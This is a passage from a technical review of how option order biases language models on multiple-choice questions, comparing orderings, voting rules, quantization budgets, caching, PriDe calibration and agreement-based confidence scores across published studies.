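Williams orderings left less variance than cyclic ones on all seven models in the study. They also made the combined answer less dependent on the order the list started in. For Qwen3.8-27B, the answer changed between random starting orders 9.7% of the time with Williams orderings and 14.2% of the time with cyclic ones.

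The gain in accuracy is much less certain. It averaged 0.69 points over all seven models, which missed Yuan and Yuan's preset significance threshold. Olmo-3-7B and Nemotron-3-30B did slightly better with plain rotation. This fits an older result from Zheng and colleagues, who found no notable difference between several sets of orderings balanced over letters. However, they measured accuracy and the imbalance between letters, neither of which would reveal much about sequence.

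The theory also helps explain Liu and colleagues' finding, described in the previous section, that eight random orderings did slightly better than ten rotations. The variance that random shuffles leave is roughly inversely proportional to the number of calls. With as many shuffles as options, 21.7% of the variance remains for four options and 10.0% for ten. Rotation leaves all of the variance that comes from precedence cycles, however long the list. Random shuffles can therefore do better than rotation on long lists if these cycles are strong enough.

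Most of this evidence comes from lists of six or more options, but some comes from lists of four. *Bits or permutations?* compares the average over four rotations of a list with the average over four rotations of its reversal. The two averages gave different answers on 19.3% of questions for Qwen3-0.6B and 15.3% for Qwen3-1.7B. A fixed letter preference can't be the reason, because each option appears once under each letter in both sets. Yuan and Yuan had five models judge which of four responses was best, and found that Williams orderings left the least variance for all five.

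For an even number of options, there seems to be little reason to prefer plain rotation over the Williams set, which needs the same number of calls. The case for the Williams set is strongest when the agreement score matters. Answers can agree across rotations because every rotation has the same circular sequence, and a check that uses only rotations can't detect this.

### Counting votes or averaging probabilities

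There are three common ways to combine the answers. A plurality vote picks the content the model chose in the most orderings. The mean probability averages each content's probabilities across orderings, and the mean log-probability averages their logarithms, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean described in the previous section. The names in the literature are unreliable. For example, *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (Guda, Francis and colleagues, 2025) uses "majority voting" for a mean of probabilities.

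The choice of voting rule often depends on what the model service returns. Hanna and Feng counted votes because the services they used did not return the full probabilities. Counting votes loses little accuracy. *Bits or permutations?* tested all three rules on four rotations with compressed versions of its two models. The mean log-probability beat the plurality vote by 0.5 points on the smaller model and 0.2 on the larger. Its lead over the mean probability was 0.1 points on the smaller model and 0.0 on the larger. All four differences were within the margin of error.

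The rules differ more in how stable the combined answer is. On the smaller compressed model, switching from rotations of the list to rotations of its reversal changed 32.7% of the answers with the plurality vote, 31.0% with the mean probability and 27.1% with the mean log-probability. The fewest answers changed with the mean log-probability in all eight combinations of model and compression that still scored clearly above chance. The plurality vote probably came last because it ignores how narrowly each answer beat the other options. The mean log-probability is therefore a reasonable default when a service returns probabilities for every option. If the service returns only letters, using the plurality vote instead loses little.

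Four orderings of a four-option question can produce a tie between two contents with two votes each, or a four-way tie with one vote each. A strong letter preference produces the four-way tie under rotation, as on the radiator question.

The tie-break in *Bits or permutations?* adds a thousandth of each option's mean probability to its vote count. Since a probability is at most 1, the addition can break a tie but can't overturn a one-vote lead.

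If a vote is tied and the model's probabilities aren't available, one can ask again under more orderings or use an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the tied option whose text comes first alphabetically. The alphabetical rule gives the same result whatever order the options were listed in. Choosing the tied option that was listed first would bring back the dependence on order that the vote is supposed to remove. If the system can abstain, a tie is also an obvious case for abstaining, because agreement is then at most 0.5.

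### What each extra ordering buys

Every ordering requires another run of the model, and you could spend the same money on something else. *Bits or permutations?*, a November 2026 study by three Intel researchers, compares extra orderings with storing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) more precisely. People who run models on their own machines often round the weights to fewer bits, which saves memory but can make the answers worse.

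The study tested two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, each on 1,200 four-option questions, with 300 from each of four benchmarks (two on school science, MMLU, and one on plausible continuations of a text). The researchers read the answers from the probabilities of the option letters and averaged those probabilities over one to four cyclic orderings.

At full precision, which is 16 bits per weight, Qwen3-0.6B got 49.4% right with one ordering. A second ordering added 3.5 points, and four orderings added 5.3 in all. Qwen3-1.7B started at 67.4% and gained 3.2 points from the second ordering and 3.8 from four. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking just once more. Accuracy with rounded weights, in per cent:

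| Model and weights | 1 ordering | 2 orderings | 3 orderings | 4 orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 6 bits | 51.2 | 53.6 | 54.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 4 bits | 35.1 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 6 bits | 68.3 | 70.6 | 71.4 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4 bits | 61.8 | 64.8 | 65.6 | 66.8 |

The exception is the smaller model at 4 bits, which still gained more than three points from the fourth ordering. Rounding had given it a severe preference for the letter A, which it chose 78% of the time. Two or three rotations can't balance such a preference, because only some of the options have then appeared at A. Averaging can recover a preference for the right content only if the model still has one. At 3 bits both models were close to guessing, and four orderings raised their accuracy by less than 1.5 points.

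To compare the two ways of spending a budget, the study counts how much weight data the computer has to read, with one run at 16 bits costing 1. A run at 6 bits then costs 0.39 and a run at 4 bits 0.27. Some of the ways to spend roughly one unit:

| Setting | Cost | Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, 1 ordering | 1.00 | 49.4 | 67.4 |
| 6 bits, 2 orderings | 0.78 | 53.6 | 70.6 |
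| 4 bits, 4 orderings | 1.06 | 47.8 | 66.8 |

Rounding the weights to 6 bits didn't reduce accuracy, so the compute it saved could be used to run a second ordering, for a clear net gain. Rounding to 4 bits reduced accuracy by more than voting over four orderings could recover. The study recommends using 6-bit weights and putting the rest of the budget into running up to four orderings.

This advice may not carry over to other settings. Both models are tiny by current standards, and rounding and reordering usually degrade larger models less. The study rounded the weights in the simplest way, and better methods do less damage at 4 bits. It also left one large block of weights at 16 bits without counting the extra resources this requires. If the computer reads that block in full, a 6-bit run uses 0.50 to 0.55 of the resources of a full-precision run, so two 6-bit runs use at least as much as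 one full-precision run.

The resources an ordering needs also depend on how the software runs it. If the computer processes all four orderings of a question together, it reads the model's weights only once, so the three extra orderings add nothing by the study's measure. That measure ignores the extra computation they require, but there is still a much stronger case for using all four if they can run as a batch.

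### Reading the question only once

The orderings of a question share most of their text. Since each token can draw only on the ones before it, a question that comes before the options produces the same internal values under every ordering, and the software can store them and reuse them. Guda and colleagues built a version of averaging that does this. With Q tokens in the question (including any background text), O tokens in the options and k orderings, the share of tokens saved is

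(k − 1) × Q ÷ (k × (Q + O))

With a 120-token question and 80 tokens of options, the saving is 45% over four orderings and 57.5% over 24. The saving cannot exceed the question's share of the prompt, which is 60% here, so it is largest when a long document or patient record comes before a few short options. Guda and colleagues report savings of up to 54.4%, but only about 36% on a set of school science questions.

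Running time fell by at least 84% on every model and dataset, more than token use did. The software also ran the orderings as a batch, which probably explains much of the difference.

Caching should leave the answers unchanged, so it has almost no downside for anyone who controls the software. It helps less when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning comes after the options, so the model has to write it again for each ordering, and it is often far longer than the question. Guda and colleagues averaged over all 24 orderings of a four-option question, which would be hard to justify if the model had to write out its reasoning 24 times. When fine-tuning a model on questions with more than four options, they capped the number of orderings at 24.

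### Stopping early

Easy questions rarely need every ordering. *OrderGuard*, a software package for choosing among listed options, averages the probabilities after each new ordering and stops once the average barely changes. It measures the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The example in its documentation uses three to seven orderings and a threshold of 0.005.

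One rule for plain votes is to stop when the leading answer is a set number of votes ahead. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) uses this rule as a baseline for resampling. The rule would also work for reordered options, but the resampling results are weak evidence of how many calls it would save there.

When votes come from different orderings, stopping early can leave the options unevenly spread across the letters. With four options, neither three nor seven orderings can put every option at every letter equally often, so the average may stabilize while still reflecting the model's preference for certain letters.

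Stopping early also makes the agreement score less informative. If the first three of four orderings give the same answer, the fourth can't change the outcome of a plurality vote, so skipping it doesn't affect the answer. But the agreement over all four could have been either 0.75 or 1, and without the fourth run there is no way to tell which. A system that uses agreement to decide when to abstain should either run the full set or record how many orderings it ran, so that three out of three isn't treated as four out of four.

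### Estimating the letter preference once

PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids most of the extra calls. It measures the model's letter preference on a small sample of questions and corrects all the other answers for it:

1. Take about 5% of the questions and ask each under all K rotations. Answer these questions by averaging the probabilities as usual.
2. For each of them, take the geometric mean of the probabilities that each *letter* received over the rotations, and rescale the results to add up to 1.
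3. Average these estimates over the sample.
4. Ask every other question once, divide each letter's probability by the estimated preference for that letter, and choose the largest result.

The second step reverses the cancellation in the previous section. Over a full set of rotations, each letter is paired with each content once, so the support for the contents is the same for every letter and drops out, leaving only the letter preference. On the invented question, this gives 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D, exactly the values used to construct it. Dividing the first ordering's probabilities by these values changes the answer from X, which is wrong, to W, which is right, with a single call. None of the steps requires knowing the correct answers.

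With four options, the cost is 5% of the questions at four calls and 95% at one, or 1.15 calls per question on average. Zheng and colleagues compared PriDe with full rotation on 20 models. The changes are averages, in points:

| Benchmark | PriDe, accuracy | Rotation, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +1.2 | +4.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | +1.3 | +5.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (five options) | +1.7 | +7.9 |

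On ARC-Challenge, PriDe reduced the imbalance in accuracy between letters by 5.6 points, compared with 8.6 for rotation. PriDe therefore achieved about two thirds of rotation's effect on balance, but less than a quarter of its gain in accuracy.

This is probably because PriDe corrects every question for the same average preference. The correction removes a general preference for A, but not preferences that vary from question to question, which Liu and colleagues found to be most of the problem in their model. Guda and colleagues found that PriDe nearly tripled the variance of an option's probability across orderings, averaged over their models and datasets, although it raised accuracy in the original order.

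More recent models show a similar gap. In Yuan and Yuan's six-option test, PriDe changed the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B from 64.0% to 63.6% and that of Gemma-4-31B from 69.8% to 70.8%, while rotation raised them to 68.9% and 75.6%. On ordinal scales, Wang and colleagues found that PriDe slightly increased the share of ratings that changed when the scale was reversed.

PriDe also needs the model's answer probabilities. These were not available for gpt-3.5-turbo, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them from 100 sampled answers, which takes far more calls than the method saves. The estimated preference carried over reasonably well from one subject to another. Accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different, so they recommend estimating the preference again when the type of question changes.

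The larger drawback for a system that abstains is that 95% of the questions are answered under only one ordering, so there is no agreement to measure. The corrected probability from that ordering can still serve as a confidence score. Zheng and colleagues also combined PriDe with two or three rotations on part of the questions, which improved on using those rotations alone. Those questions get an agreement score, but with two orderings it shows only whether the two answers matched.

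## How much accuracy the vote adds

The gain depends mostly on how often the model is wrong. Small models have recently gained between about zero and five points from voting over a question's rotations. Models that reason at length and get 97% or more right have little left to gain. Hard questions leave more room for improvement. In Yuan and Yuan's six-option test, voting over six rotations added 4.9 and 5.8 points for two open models with about 30 billion parameters. The best-known figure, 2.2 points, comes from a 2023 experiment that changed more than the order of the options.

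### Medprompt and its sequel

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, had GPT-4 answer medical exam questions using a method they called Medprompt, which combined three techniques. The prompt included solved examples similar to the question, with reasoning that GPT-4 had written earlier. GPT-4 then reasoned through the question five times, each time with the options shuffled, and Medprompt took the majority answer. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Medprompt scored just over 90%, about nine points more than a simpler prompt. Nori and colleagues attributed 2.2 points to the shuffled vote.

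That figure mixes two effects, because each run had both a new order and a new, randomly drawn chain of reasoning. Resampling with a vote can raise accuracy even if the order never changes, since a chain that goes wrong by chance will usually lose to the others. To separate the effects, one would compare three scores on the same questions:

1. The average accuracy of single runs.
2. The accuracy of a vote over five runs that all use the same ordering.
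3. The accuracy of a vote over five runs that each use a different ordering.

The second score minus the first is the gain from resampling, and the third minus the second is the additional gain from reordering. The second score should be an average over several starting orders, because resampling with a single order doesn't remove that order's effect on accuracy.

The sequel, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), gives two reasons for shuffling: it offsets position preferences, and it makes the chains of reasoning more varied. The three scores are not enough to separate these effects. A fourth score could help if it came from five runs that keep the order but change something irrelevant, such as the wording of the instruction.

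The sequel tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. With a plain prompt and no examples, it scored 96.0% on MedQA, nearly six points more than GPT-4 with Medprompt. Adding solved examples now lowered accuracy. The shuffled vote still raised accuracy on every benchmark, but Nori and colleagues warn that it uses a lot of resources, which users need to weigh against the gain. The sequel doesn't isolate the effect of order either. Users couldn't turn off the model's randomness because OpenAI had fixed that setting, so every extra run was also a new random draw.

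### Small models, with and without reasoning

Hanna and Feng turned random decoding off, so their votes come much closer to isolating the effect of order. They put 1,140 MMLU questions to four small models from 2024 and 2025, under every rotation of the options. They also tried two other ways of dealing with order. In one, the model saw a single option at a time and scored it from 0 to 100. In the other, it answered without seeing the options, and a second call matched its answer to one of them. None of these methods needs to know the correct answers. Accuracy, in per cent:

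| Method | Calls | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordering | 1 | 59.1 | 74.3 | 81.8 | 84.5 |
| Vote over rotations | 4 | 61.9 | 75.2 | 82.1 | 85.4 |
| Each option scored alone | 4 | 55.9 | 67.5 | 82.5 | 85.9 |
| Answer first, then match | 2 | 59.4 | 68.5 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| Reasoning, one ordering | 1 | 65.6 | 75.3 | 89.1 | 86.8 |
| Reasoning, vote over rotations | 4 | 70.7 | 78.4 | 88.9 | 90.3 |

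Without reasoning, the vote added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. On ARC-Challenge, the set of school science questions, it added between 0.3 and 3.4. Llama gained the most in both cases, and it was also wrong most often and changed its answers most often.

On MMLU, scoring each option alone did slightly better than the vote with GPT-4.1 mini and Claude, but much worse with Qwen and Llama. Those two models gave nearly all their scores in multiples of five, so two or more options tied for first on about a quarter of the questions. The method also did badly on options such as "all of the above", which mean little when the model can't see the other options.

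Claude's gain of one point may have little to do with order. In the single-ordering test, 35 of its answers contained no readable letter and counted as wrong. The vote reduced that number to 13, because a question needed only one readable answer to count as readable. Among questions with a readable result, accuracy was 87.1% with one ordering and 86.4% with the vote. Repeating only the questions with a missing letter would probably have recovered most of the gain with far fewer queries.

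Asking for reasoning before the answer letter helped GPT-4.1 mini and Llama far more than the vote did, and it took only one call, though a longer one. Across both benchmarks, the vote added more accuracy with reasoning than without it in seven of eight comparisons. On MMLU with reasoning, the vote added 3.5 points for Claude, 3.2 for Qwen and 5.1 for Llama, and nothing for GPT-4.1 mini.

Cancelling a general letter preference can't be the main reason for this, because Llama had almost none left to cancel when it reasoned. The standard deviation of its accuracy across positions of the correct answer was 5.6 points without reasoning and only 0.8 with it, yet the vote added more accuracy with reasoning. Llama's answers were still unstable, with 53% of them changing across the rotations. The vote may have helped mainly by averaging over chains of reasoning that differed between orderings, which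 resampling can do too. Preferences that vary from question to question may also have contributed, since they can average out across questions and not show up in the 0.8.

### Strong reasoning models

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested resampling without reordering. The LSAT is the American law school admission test, and its questions have five options. Ku gave 1,037 of them to eight reasoning models, first in the original order and then with the options shuffled once. In a separate experiment, each model answered every question five times, with no reordering, and the majority answer won. Accuracy and unanimity, in per cent:

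| Model | Original order | Shuffled once | First of five runs | Vote of five runs | All five runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 99.0 | 92.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.1 | 98.0 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 98.5 | 97.6 | 98.6 | 93.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 97.1 | 97.8 | 94.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.2 | 98.4 | 92.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.2 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 88.9 |
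| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.5 | 58.7 | 62.6 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 68.9 | 44.6 |

The two small models at the bottom gained 3.9 and 4.9 points from resampling alone, about as much as Hanna and Feng's small models gained from rotation combined with reasoning. The models and questions differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but quite possibly most of Medprompt's 2.2-point gain came from resampling. If so, a practitioner who already takes five samples per question should expect less than the published gains from shuffling the answer order between samples. Shuffling adds almost no compute, though, so there is little reason not to do it.

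For the strong models, the measured gains probably overstate how much the vote helps. GPT-5 went from 97.3% on the first of five runs to 99.0% with the vote, but it had scored 98.8% on the same questions in the earlier single run, 0.2 points below the vote. For four of the five strongest models, the earlier run was within 0.2 points of the vote. The first of five runs is therefore a poor baseline. The average of all five is better and needs no extra calls.

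According to Ku, the gains are small because strong models typically repeat the same wrong answer in all five runs. This is only partly true of GPT-5. Its first run missed 28 questions, and the vote got 18 of them right, so at most 10 can have had the same wrong answer five times. The explanation fits better on a more recent test with 77 questions, where voting changed nothing for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-R1.

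Reasoning affected accuracy more than shuffling or voting did. With reasoning turned off, accuracy fell by 3.4 points for GPT-5 and 2.5 points for Claude Opus 4. Newer models have replaced most of the models tested, and voting can hardly help them more on the LSAT, because so few errors remain to correct. Voting might still add several points on harder questions, but the LSAT results can't show this.

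### Why an average can hold still while answers change

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, tested whether shuffling the answer options affected DeepSeek V3's accuracy on six sets of medical questions. With the original options, its average accuracy was 66.70% before shuffling and 67.02% after. They concluded that option order does not meaningfully affect performance. The averages support this conclusion, but they are weak evidence about individual answers.

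Accuracy on individual sets changed more than the average across sets did. It rose by 1.6 points on MedBullets and fell by 0.8 points on a set drawn from *The Lancet*. The MedBullets gain may be noise, since accuracy on the unshuffled MedBullets questions had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across repeated runs.

Shuffling the options can change individual answers far more than it changes accuracy. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, and on 200 of them it always picks whatever is listed at A. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, it gets about 50 of those 200 right. A random shuffle puts a different option at A on about 150 of the 200, so the model changes its answer on those. The correct answers are still spread evenly, so it again gets about 50 right, and accuracy stays about the same even though about 15% of all its answers have changed. Moving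 every correct answer to A, as Zheng and colleagues did, would reveal the preference.

The same reasoning applies to Ku's shuffling test. DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B got 150 questions right only in the original order and 158 right only in the shuffled one. Ku takes these nearly equal counts as a sign that the changes were random and unrelated to position. But a model with a strong letter preference would also produce nearly equal counts after a single shuffle. Two other findings in the same study support Ku's conclusion better. The models chose the five letters about equally often, and DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B was unstable even when the order stayed the same.

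A vote can turn only some of these changes into gains. Compare the vote with the average accuracy of the single orderings, for one question with four rotations:

- If the model is right under three rotations, the single orderings average 0.75 and the vote scores 1, a gain of 0.25.
- If it is right under one rotation and gives the same wrong answer under the other three, the average is 0.25 and the vote scores 0, a loss of 0.25.
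- If its answer never changes, the vote gains nothing.

The vote's total gain depends on how many wrong answers it corrects compared with how many right ones it spoils. GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer on 231 of Hanna and Feng's MMLU questions when the options were shuffled. Compared with the original ordering, the vote corrected 28 answers and spoiled 25. A high flip rate therefore doesn't guarantee a gain, and some of the apparent increase in stability comes from the vote settling on wrong answers.

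A low flip rate rules out a large gain from voting, and accurate models tend to have low flip rates. Ok and colleagues point out that if the answer to a question flips between orders, at least one of the answers must be wrong. With four rotations, a model with an average accuracy of 98% can therefore flip on at most 8% of questions. Across their 41 models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95.

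### Testing a gain on paired questions

A vote can look very effective in a small test. The system in *PageRecall* uses Claude Sonnet 5 to answer questions about research papers. It asks each multiple-choice question with the options in their original order, in reverse and in one rotation, then takes a majority vote. On 41 development questions, two changed answers raised accuracy from 0.854 to 0.902. On 50 test questions, four changed answers raised it from 0.840 to 0.920.

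The single answer and the vote cover the same questions, so the test should compare them question by question. It uses only the number of questions the vote fixed (wrong before, right after) and the number it broke (right before, wrong after). If the vote had no real effect on accuracy, each of these questions would be equally likely to have been fixed or broken. McNemar's exact test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.

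| Test | Questions | Fixed | Broken | Gain, points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PageRecall*, development | 41 | 2 | 0 | +4.9 | 0.50 |
| *PageRecall*, test | 50 | 4 | 0 | +8.0 | 0.13 |
| Hanna and Feng, GPT-4.1 mini | 1,140 | 28 | 25 | +0.3 | 0.78 |
| Hanna and Feng, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,140 | 45 | 34 | +1.0 | 0.26 |
| Hanna and Feng, Qwen2.5-7B | 1,140 | 53 | 43 | +0.9 | 0.36 |
| Ku, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B (resampling) | 1,037 | 99 | 48 | +4.9 | below 0.001 |

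On the development set, the vote fixed two answers and broke none. Chance alone would produce a split that one-sided half the time, so this is no evidence of a gain. Across both *PageRecall* sets, the vote fixed six answers and broke none, for a p-value of 0.03. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because the vote was adopted only after it had done well on the development set. The system also had no control over random decoding, so some of the corrections may come from resampling. The vote was meant to counter a preference for D, but the number of D answers in the test fell only from 22 to 20, and at most three of the four test corrections can have changed an answer from D to another letter.

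A p-value doesn't say how large the gain might be. With F answers fixed and B broken out of n questions, the gain is (F − B) ÷ n and its standard error is approximately

√(F + B − (F − B)² ÷ n) ÷ n

For GPT-4.1 mini, this gives a gain of 0.3 points, with a 95% margin of about 1.25 points either way. Hanna and Feng's result is therefore compatible with a real gain of 1.5 points or a small loss. Treating the two scores as if they came from different questions would widen the margin to about 3.2 points, which is larger than most of the gains in this section.

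The same arithmetic gives the number of questions a test needs. If d is the share of questions that the vote changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and g is the true gain in accuracy, both as fractions, a test needs roughly 7.84 × d ÷ g² questions to have an 80% chance of a significant result. Detecting a one-point gain takes about 3,900 questions if the vote changes 5% of them in this way, and detecting a three-point gain takes about 700 if it changes 8%. Hanna and Feng's 1,140 questions were too few to detect a one-point gain reliably.

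McNemar's test needs a single right-or-wrong result from each method on each question, so it can't use the average of several orderings as its baseline. To measure the gain over that average, one can subtract the share of orderings that were right from the vote's score (0 or 1) on each question, then average the differences. A bootstrap gives the margin of error by drawing the same number of questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculating the gain. This is done a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. *Bits or permutations?* calculates its margins of error this way.

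If a developer tries several sets of orderings or voting rules and keeps the best, the winning score will be partly luck. In 2023, Nori and colleagues guarded against this by setting aside a random fifth of each benchmark and not looking at it until they had finished designing Medprompt. Medprompt scored slightly higher on the held-back questions than on the rest.

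## Agreement across orderings as a measure of confidence

Voting can be worthwhile even when it corrects few answers, if the split between the orderings helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. An answer that wins under all four orderings seems more likely to be right than one that wins under two. How much more likely depends on the model. If the model barely reacts to order, a unanimous vote provides almost no information.

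### Five scores from one set of answers

The invented question used earlier, where W is correct, had these probabilities over its four rotations:

| Options at A, B, C, D | W | X | Y | Z | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, W, Y, Z | 0.286 | 0.536 | 0.143 | 0.036 | X |
| Z, X, W, Y | 0.381 | 0.286 | 0.095 | 0.238 | W |
| Y, Z, X, W | 0.182 | 0.273 | 0.455 | 0.091 | Y |
| W, Y, Z, X | 0.690 | 0.103 | 0.138 | 0.069 | W |

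Two of the scores below use *entropy*, H, which measures how evenly a total is spread over the options. If p is each option's share of the total, then H = −Σ p ln p. H is 0 when one option has the whole total and 1.39 when four options have a quarter each.

| Score | Calculation | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | orderings that chose the permutation vote ÷ all orderings | 0.50 |
| Vote entropy | H of the shares of the vote (½, ¼ and ¼) | 1.04 |
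| Top mean probability | highest average probability of any content | 0.385 |
| Variance across orderings | variance of each content's probability over the orderings, averaged over the contents | 0.022 |
| Divergence between orderings | H of the average probabilities − average H of the single orderings | 0.153 |

High agreement and a high top mean probability indicate confidence, while high values of the other three measures indicate doubt. Agreement and vote entropy can be calculated from the chosen answers alone, but the rest require probabilities.

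Agreement and vote entropy can rank questions differently. A 2–1–1 split and a 2–2 tie both have an agreement of 0.5, but the tie has lower entropy (0.69 against 1.04) and so counts as more certain. This is hard to defend if the score is meant to show whether to trust the winner, because the winner of a tie is arbitrary. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, apply vote entropy to five repeated answers to the same prompt. They suggest that most of the useful information is in whether all five agree, so the choice between the two scores probably matters little with few orderings.

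Guda and colleagues also use the variance, but they compute it over all orderings, not only the rotations. For W alone it is 0.036, because W's probability ranges from 0.18 to 0.69. The divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence that OrderGuard uses to stop early, extended from two sets of probabilities to four. Both scores count changes among options that had no chance of winning. Both are also zero for a model that gives every option 0.25 under every ordering, even though those probabilities don't favor any answer.

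With two orderings, agreement shows only whether the answer changed. Khan and Allan Kevin T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested a graded alternative. They asked each question again with the options shifted by one place, and measured the probability that the second ordering gave to the first ordering's answer. In the example, the first answer was X, which is wrong, and its probability of only 0.286 under the second ordering is a useful warning.

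### What agreement measures

Under the product formula, a letter's probability is proportional to the support for the content listed there times the preference for the letter. Option s therefore beats option t in a given ordering when

support for s ÷ support for t > preference for t's letter ÷ preference for s's letter

To win the ordering, s has to pass this test against every other option. The model in the example has a preference of 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D. W has 1.33 times the support of X, twice that of Y and four times that of Z. These are the ratios it needs:

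| Options at A, B, C, D | To beat X (has 1.33) | To beat Y (has 2) | To beat Z (has 4) | W wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, W, Y, Z | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | no |
| Z, X, W, Y | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | yes |
| Y, Z, X, W | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | no |
| W, Y, Z, X | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | yes |

To win in every rotation, W would need more than 2.5 times the support of X, 5 times that of Y and 2.5 times that of Z. The three rivals together would then have less support than W, since 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1. For this model and these rotations, a unanimous vote for W therefore guarantees that W has more than half of the support. Running all 24 orderings would raise the guarantee to 0.625, because W would have to beat each rival at least once with W at D and the rival at A.

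Agreement is the share of orderings in which the leading option's support overcomes the model's letter preference. If the model has no letter preference, agreement can't distinguish a narrow lead from a wide one, because the leading option needs only more support than each rival to win every ordering. An option with a support of 0.26 then has an agreement of 1 against rivals with 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, the same as an option with a support of 0.99.

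Too large a handicap also makes agreement uninformative. If the preference for A were 0.97 and that for every other letter 0.01, an option would need 97 times its rival's support to win when the rival was at A. Nearly every question would then have an agreement of 0.25. *Bits or permutations?* gives a real example, a question about which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. Qwen3-0.6B correctly chose "flashlights and extra batteries" under eight orderings. With its weights rounded to 4 bits, it answered A under all four rotations, so agreement fell to 0.25. The average probabilities still favoured the right answer, by 0.38 to 0.24 for the runner-up. The low agreement came from the letter preference, so it would have been a poor reason to distrust the vote.

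Agreement is therefore most useful when the handicap is about as large as the leads that separate secure answers from insecure ones. But nobody sets the size of the handicap, and it may vary from question to question, as it seemed to in Liu and colleagues' model. Two questions can then both have an agreement of 0.75 but quite different amounts of support for their answers.

The product formula is also incomplete, since options can influence each other in ways that rotation doesn't cancel. The argument doesn't depend entirely on the formula, because any effect of order can serve as the handicap. A model with no letter preference may still split its votes when the leading options are close. But the guaranteed minimum of 0.5 does require the formula to hold.

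A larger limitation is that support shows only which option the model favours. When a model strongly favours a wrong option, the vote is unanimous and wrong. A question is *stable-wrong* if the model gives the same wrong answer under every ordering tried.

### Models trained to ignore order

Developers can train a model to react less to the order of the options. Guda and colleagues fine-tuned models to reduce the variance of each option's probability across orderings, and cut it by 58% on average. A model could bring this variance to zero by giving every option the same probability, so they added a penalty on entropy, which rewards the model for concentrating its probability on one option. Neither part of the training uses the correct answers, so the model learns to be consistent and confident whether it is right or wrong. After this training, a unanimous vote across orderings should be weaker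 evidence that the answer is correct than it was before.

*Maya a1* has figures from before and after a related kind of training. Laya is a decision model, and Maya-v1 is a version of it fine-tuned on questions with shuffled options. The study sorted 951 questions into thirds by Laya's average confidence across orderings, then applied the same cut-offs to Maya-v1:

| Confidence | Laya, questions | Laya, answer changed | Maya-v1, questions | Maya-v1, answer changed |
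|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 317 | 53.9% | 19 | 73.7% |
| Middle | 317 | 15.8% | 171 | 28.7% |
| Highest | 317 | 7.6% | 761 | 0.7% |

Overall, the share of questions whose answer changed fell from about 26% to 7%. The remaining changes were concentrated on questions where Maya-v1 was least confident, so disagreement still indicated doubt. But about 93% of the questions now had a unanimous answer, so unanimity is of little use for deciding which answers to trust.

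A score can also be steady across orderings because it is nearly the same for every answer. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a reasoning model's stated confidence hardly changed with the order of the options, but it was close to 0.9 for almost every answer, right or wrong.

The probabilities have less of this problem. On the question with supports of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, agreement is 1 but the top mean probability is 0.26, which correctly indicates that the model is close to guessing. The top mean probability is therefore the more sensible score for a model that rarely reacts to order, unless training has also made the probabilities overconfident.

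### Flips as a sign of uncertainty

If the derivation is right, answers should flip mainly when the leading options are close. Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy, which seems to support this. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because high accuracy limits how often answers can flip, whatever the cause of the flips. On four-option benchmarks, this limit could account for the whole correlation where it applied. It has no effect on pairs of model and benchmark with an accuracy of 75% or less, and the correlation for those pairs was still −0.88, so the limit can't be the only reason less accurate models flip more.

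This compares whole benchmarks, but a confidence score has to work on single questions. Ok and colleagues tested whether the gap between the two highest letter probabilities under the original ordering predicts which questions flip. They measured this with the *AUROC*, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen question that flips has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The median over their models and benchmarks was 0.85.

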